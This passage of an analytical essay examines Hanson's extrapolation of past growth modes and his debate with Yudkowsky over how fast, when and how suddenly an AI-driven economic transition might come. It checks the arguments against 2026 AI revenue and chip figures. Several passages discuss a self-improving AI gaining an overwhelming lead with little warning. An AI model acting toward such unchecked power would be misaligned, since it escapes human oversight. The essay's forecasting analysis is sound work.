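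A pattern can support a good forecast even if nobody can explain it. Sailors could predict tides from old records long before Newton explained them, because people had seen thousands of tides and conditions changed little from one to the next. If engineers had dammed the harbour mouth, the records would have become useless. Hanson's pattern is a much weaker basis for a forecast than a tide table because it includes only two or three speed-ups, and AI might change the conditions for growth as much as a dam would change the tides in a harbour.

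Even if nothing important had changed, so few past cases would leave a wide range of predictions for the next speed-up. Suppose it comes from the same distribution as Hanson's three past speed-ups of 150, 250 and 60 times, and that the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve. A standard calculation gives an 80% chance that the next one falls between about 27 and 630 times. The doubling time would then fall from 15 years to between nine days and seven months. Without the era of brains, only the speed-ups of 250 and 60 remain, and the range for the new doubling time widens to between one day and five and a half years.

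Hanson puts the chance of a break in the series at a quarter to a half, which leaves at least an even chance that it continues. That seems too high for a pattern with so few cases and no agreed cause. The record is better evidence that growth need not stay near its present rate, because the world economy has already sped up from a very slow one.

The four explanations lead to different predictions. Some entries below are inferences, because supporters of the feedback and separate-causes explanations have not made forecasts on every point.

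| Explanation | Speed | Date | Changeover | Warning | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ways to spread innovations | Output doubles in weeks or months | Within about a century | A few years | A small sector already growing at the new pace | Many groups, with a modest advantage for the first |
| Feedback between people and ideas | Keeps rising until something runs short | When extra output again pays for extra inventors | Decades, if the feedback is as strong as in the past | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Anyone who can copy the ideas quickly |
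| Changes in the search process | No fixed figure, but possibly far faster than weeks | When an AI can improve itself well enough | Possibly very sudden | Little in economic data | Possibly a single AI |
| Separate causes | Depends on the new cause | Depends on the new cause | Depends on the new cause | Only from studying that cause | Depends on the new cause |

### How fast growth would be

Hanson calculated the next doubling time by dividing the industrial doubling time by each past speed-up. In his preferred model, output eventually doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246, the speed-up for farming, gives 1.3 weeks. The speed-ups for foragers and industry give 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

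Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, gives a much wider range, so these results are less precise than they look. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years and has past speed-ups of about 150, 270, 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up matches one of these, the new doubling time would be roughly five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years, respectively. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, and one that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold a year.

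Hanson's arithmetic in IEEE Spectrum also has a problem. He wrote that an economy doubling every 15 years would, after a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. His range fits only if the doubling time first falls to 6.3 years, as in his preferred model, and the world economy has not reached that rate.

Hanson also gave a causal argument for very fast growth. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most human work would affect nearly everything. People could build them much faster than they can raise and educate children, which Hanson thought could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. That would only cut the doubling time from 15 years to between four and eight. The rest of a 60-fold speed-up would have to come from cheaper computers and faster innovation,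 and he gave no figures for those.

The pattern also can't continue for long. If a mode with a doubling time of two weeks lasted for nine doublings, as foraging did, it would end after 18 weeks. After another 150-fold speed-up, the following mode would last less than a day. Hanson accepts that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. The past ratios don't show whether the pattern will break before the next transition or after it.

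Yudkowsky's main objection was that different causes should lead to different speeds, so it made no sense to predict monthly doubling for both slightly smarter people and a self-improving AI. If a series of drugs each raised people's intelligence by five IQ points, human thinking would change only slightly, and he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. But he saw no reason why an AI that thought millions of times faster than people, and rewrote its own program, should be limited to one doubling a month.

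Hanson replied that his forecast was unconditional, meaning it covered every innovation that might come next, and that he did not expect them all to produce the same rate. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the forecast less useful once we have some idea which innovation is coming. Suppose the drugs and the self-improving AI are equally likely to come first, and that the drugs would lead to a doubling time of seven years and the AI to a doubling time of one day. A forecast of one month would be wrong in either case.

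Yudkowsky did not offer a doubling time of his own. He allowed that progress might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and then stop, in which case no new growth mode would begin. He doubted that a single law governs all growth, so he thought that counting how often each kind of growth curve has appeared would not show which one AI will follow.

### When it would come

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that the industrial era would contain about as many doublings of world product as an earlier era. His estimate depends on the model and on which earlier era he used.

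| Method | Dates using earlier economic eras | Date using the era of brains |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials added together | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred model, counting doublings of total output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model, counting doublings of the leading part of the economy | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates have already passed without a transition. Hanson described the next transition as perhaps overdue, but the missed dates are also evidence that eras need not contain similar numbers of doublings. "Overdue" suggests that a long wait makes a discovery more likely on the next try, which is false if people find new modes by luck. If a transition needs a certain scale, the missed dates only show that the threshold is higher than he assumed.

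Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used a different method and reached a later date. In its model of saving and investment, growth can become very fast only when people put nearly as much capital as possible into making more capital. Hanson's adjusted measure of the share of capital used this way was 13% in 1750, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would approach 100% around 2150.

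In that model, a single technology could bring fast growth sooner only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment people still make, so it would have to be useful almost everywhere. AI that could do most kinds of work comes closer to that than computers did in 1998, but it would still need land, energy and materials.

In Yudkowsky's explanation, the next transition would begin when an AI could find enough improvements to itself to keep improving, so the date depends on AI research. In 2008 he and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Hanson guessed that researchers would first succeed by copying human brains into computers, in about two to six decades. AI Impacts reports that by 2019 Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away. That view is hard to reconcile with a transition in this century, unless something other than AI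 causes it.

The feedback explanation gives a date only if we assume that the loop is working, as Roodman does to get his median of 2047. If AI has to restore the loop first, the date will depend on when AI can do enough of the research, and we can learn little about that from the size of past jumps.

### How sudden it would be, and how much warning people would have

Hanson illustrated how abrupt a transition could be with one that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth is 6% faster than before. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040. In IEEE Spectrum he suggested that world output would be doubling every year within three years of a clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. This assumes a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. One that resembled the start of farming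 would be more sudden.

World product would therefore give only a few years' warning, and the earliest sign would be hard to recognize. If growth is normally 4% a year, a 6% increase in the rate brings it to only 4.24%, a change that an ordinary boom or recession would easily hide.

Hanson explained how steady progress in machines could produce such a sudden change. He compared human tasks to land and machines to a rising sea, with the tasks people do best on the highest ground. Machines take over the tasks at the shore, which often makes the remaining human work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for instance, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the wages of machinists and designers. If many tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all. In his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages therefore rise at first as machines improve, but can fall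 later as machines take over most jobs.

Hanson expected machines to become able to do most tasks at about the same time, because a computer copy of a human brain would be about as good as a person at most of them. Today's AI is much better at some kinds of work than others, so it may become able to do them gradually instead, and the same steady progress would then lead to a slower transition.

The feedback explanation implies a smoother path. With an exponent of 0.55, Roodman's estimate, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 16 years, the next seven take about 11, 7.5, 5.1, 3.5, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.1 years, or about 32 years in total. Shocks would make the real path less regular, and a stronger loop within AI research could shorten it greatly. Still, growth of 10% or 20% a year would normally come before growth of 100%, so people would notice the change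 in ordinary economic statistics.

If Yudkowsky's explanation is right, those statistics might show no sign of the transition until an AI had passed the threshold for sustained self-improvement. He used the beginning of life to illustrate how hard such a break is to foresee. An observer who had seen only stars and rocks could not have predicted squirrels by extending any trend, and might have expected the first self-copying molecules to fill their tidal pool and stop. To have any warning, the observer would have needed to understand how copying with errors leads to better copies. The equivalent for AI is to measure how much an AI's work improves its successors, which is a better guide to the threshold than world product is.

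According to AI Impacts, Hanson expected plenty of warning because progress usually comes from many small advances. He noted that no academic field owes most of its progress, as measured by citations, to a few papers. This is reasonable evidence against one brilliant discovery causing the next transition, but weaker evidence against a threshold, because many small advances can also carry an AI across one.

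### Whether a few people or companies would gain most

Hanson expected the gains from the next transition to spread fairly widely, because each past transition had favoured its first movers less than the one before. His *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) compares how many descendants the first movers left. At most a few thousand early humans seem to be the ancestors of nearly everyone alive today. When farming reached Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers contributed only about 20% to 50% of the later population, because local people learned to farm too.

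The advantage looks even smaller for industry. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans. He concluded that their share had grown less than 2.5-fold. Half divided by 18% is about 2.8, but the difference does not affect his argument.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) suggests several reasons for this decline. A lead may last for a fixed share of a doubling time, and a doubling time now covers fewer generations. If a generation is 25 years, doubling took about 9,000 generations for foragers, 36 for farmers, and less than one for industrial economies. Information also spreads more easily, so people can copy a successful group before it displaces them. Groups that depend on each other also tend to gain together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained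 little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which gained much more relative to the rest of the world.

Hanson expected the gap between competitors to narrow mainly because information spreads. In a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky, he listed other causes, such as shared technical standards and competitors' need to buy from one another. His example of an early lead that came to little was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computer tools to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson took this to show that one team can't supply all the small improvements a tool needs.

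Counting descendants is a poor way to measure who gained from industry, because Western Europeans had fewer children as they grew richer. Hanson acknowledges that they gained more in income, and a reader of his post objected that the important inequality was in power. The advantage may therefore have shrunk less than his figures suggest.

Another reader, commenting on *Outside View of Singularity*, pointed out that AI may be much easier to keep secret than farming or steam engines were. Anyone who visited a farm could learn from it, and a rival could take apart a steam engine, but a company can keep its AI's program on its own servers and sell only the results. The reader also argued that people who lost work to industrial machines could find other jobs, whereas AI might take over most of the economy.

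Hanson's account supports part of this objection. In IEEE Spectrum he expected human labour to earn only a small share of income, while people who owned land or machine businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. He thought a small part of that wealth would let everyone live comfortably, but someone would have to share it with those who owned nothing, and competition between many AI companies would not ensure that.

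Early evidence about secrecy is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in annualized revenue, so OpenAI's early lead did not keep competitors out. But Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* says that these two companies seem to make up most of the market for the most advanced AI. Every other company focused on developing such models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. Information seems to have spread enough for a strong rival to catch up, but not enough to give most developers a large share of the market.

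Yudkowsky agreed that all of Hanson's factors mattered but put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its results to improve itself. All known life descends from one early replicator, because nothing else was searching for better designs when it appeared. An AI that improved itself faster than others could copy it might gain a similar lead. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he judged that Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

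The feedback explanation suggests widespread gains only if ideas spread quickly compared with growth. A farmer who learned of a better plough a year late lost very little. In an economy that doubled every month, the leaders would grow 4,096-fold during a year's delay. This weakens Hanson's argument from history, because information would have to spread much faster than before to keep the leaders' advantage the same size.

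### Looking for early signs in AI

The test Hanson tried on scientific journals can also give a sign of the next transition before it shows up in world product. The test is to look for a small sector already growing at roughly the new pace, and AI is the obvious candidate.

Axios reports that Anthropic had revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, over 14 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. That is about 3.8 doublings in 12 months, or one every 3.2 months. Revenue had been only $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so growth had not slowed by the second. Annualized figures compiled by Epoch AI show somewhat slower growth over a longer period.

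| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue, 2025 to 2026 | 14-fold in a year | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue since it reached $1 billion | About 10-fold a year | 3.6 months |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue since it reached $1 billion | About 3.4-fold a year | 6.8 months |
| The world's stock of AI chips | About 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |
| World product, 2000 to 2019 | Doubled in 19 years | 19 years |

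The figure for chips is the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The stock of AI chips has grown about 33 times as fast as Roodman's figure for world product, and Anthropic's revenue about 70 times as fast. The revenue ratio is close to the 60-fold speed-up that came with industry, but the match means little because, as with Hanson's journals, choosing a different measure gives a different ratio. None of these measures doubles in the one to three weeks that Hanson's preferred model predicts.

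Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how fast a sector is growing. Peers's *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* explains that annualized revenue is roughly the last month's revenue multiplied by 12, so one good month can distort it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. When customers buy through other companies' cloud services, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. A company can also grow by taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the sector's total revenue.

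The generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, according to an Exponential View estimate cited by Epoch AI. That is less than 0.2% of world product, which exceeds $100 trillion. The sector is about as small as we would expect at this stage under Hanson's account, and even very fast growth in it would barely affect world product.

Hanson's warning that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down applies to AI too. In 1998, Hanson noted that computing power had doubled roughly every two years for half a century. Computing would have looked promising on his test then, but world growth did not speed up.

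The next few years should provide a much better test. If the industry's revenue doubled every seven months from June 2026, it would reach about $11 trillion by the end of 2029, or roughly a tenth of today's world product. Part of that would be spending diverted from other industries, but a sector that large and still tripling each year would visibly affect the growth of world product. If revenue growth slows well before then, AI will be one of many industries that grew quickly for a time without changing the growth rate of the whole economy.
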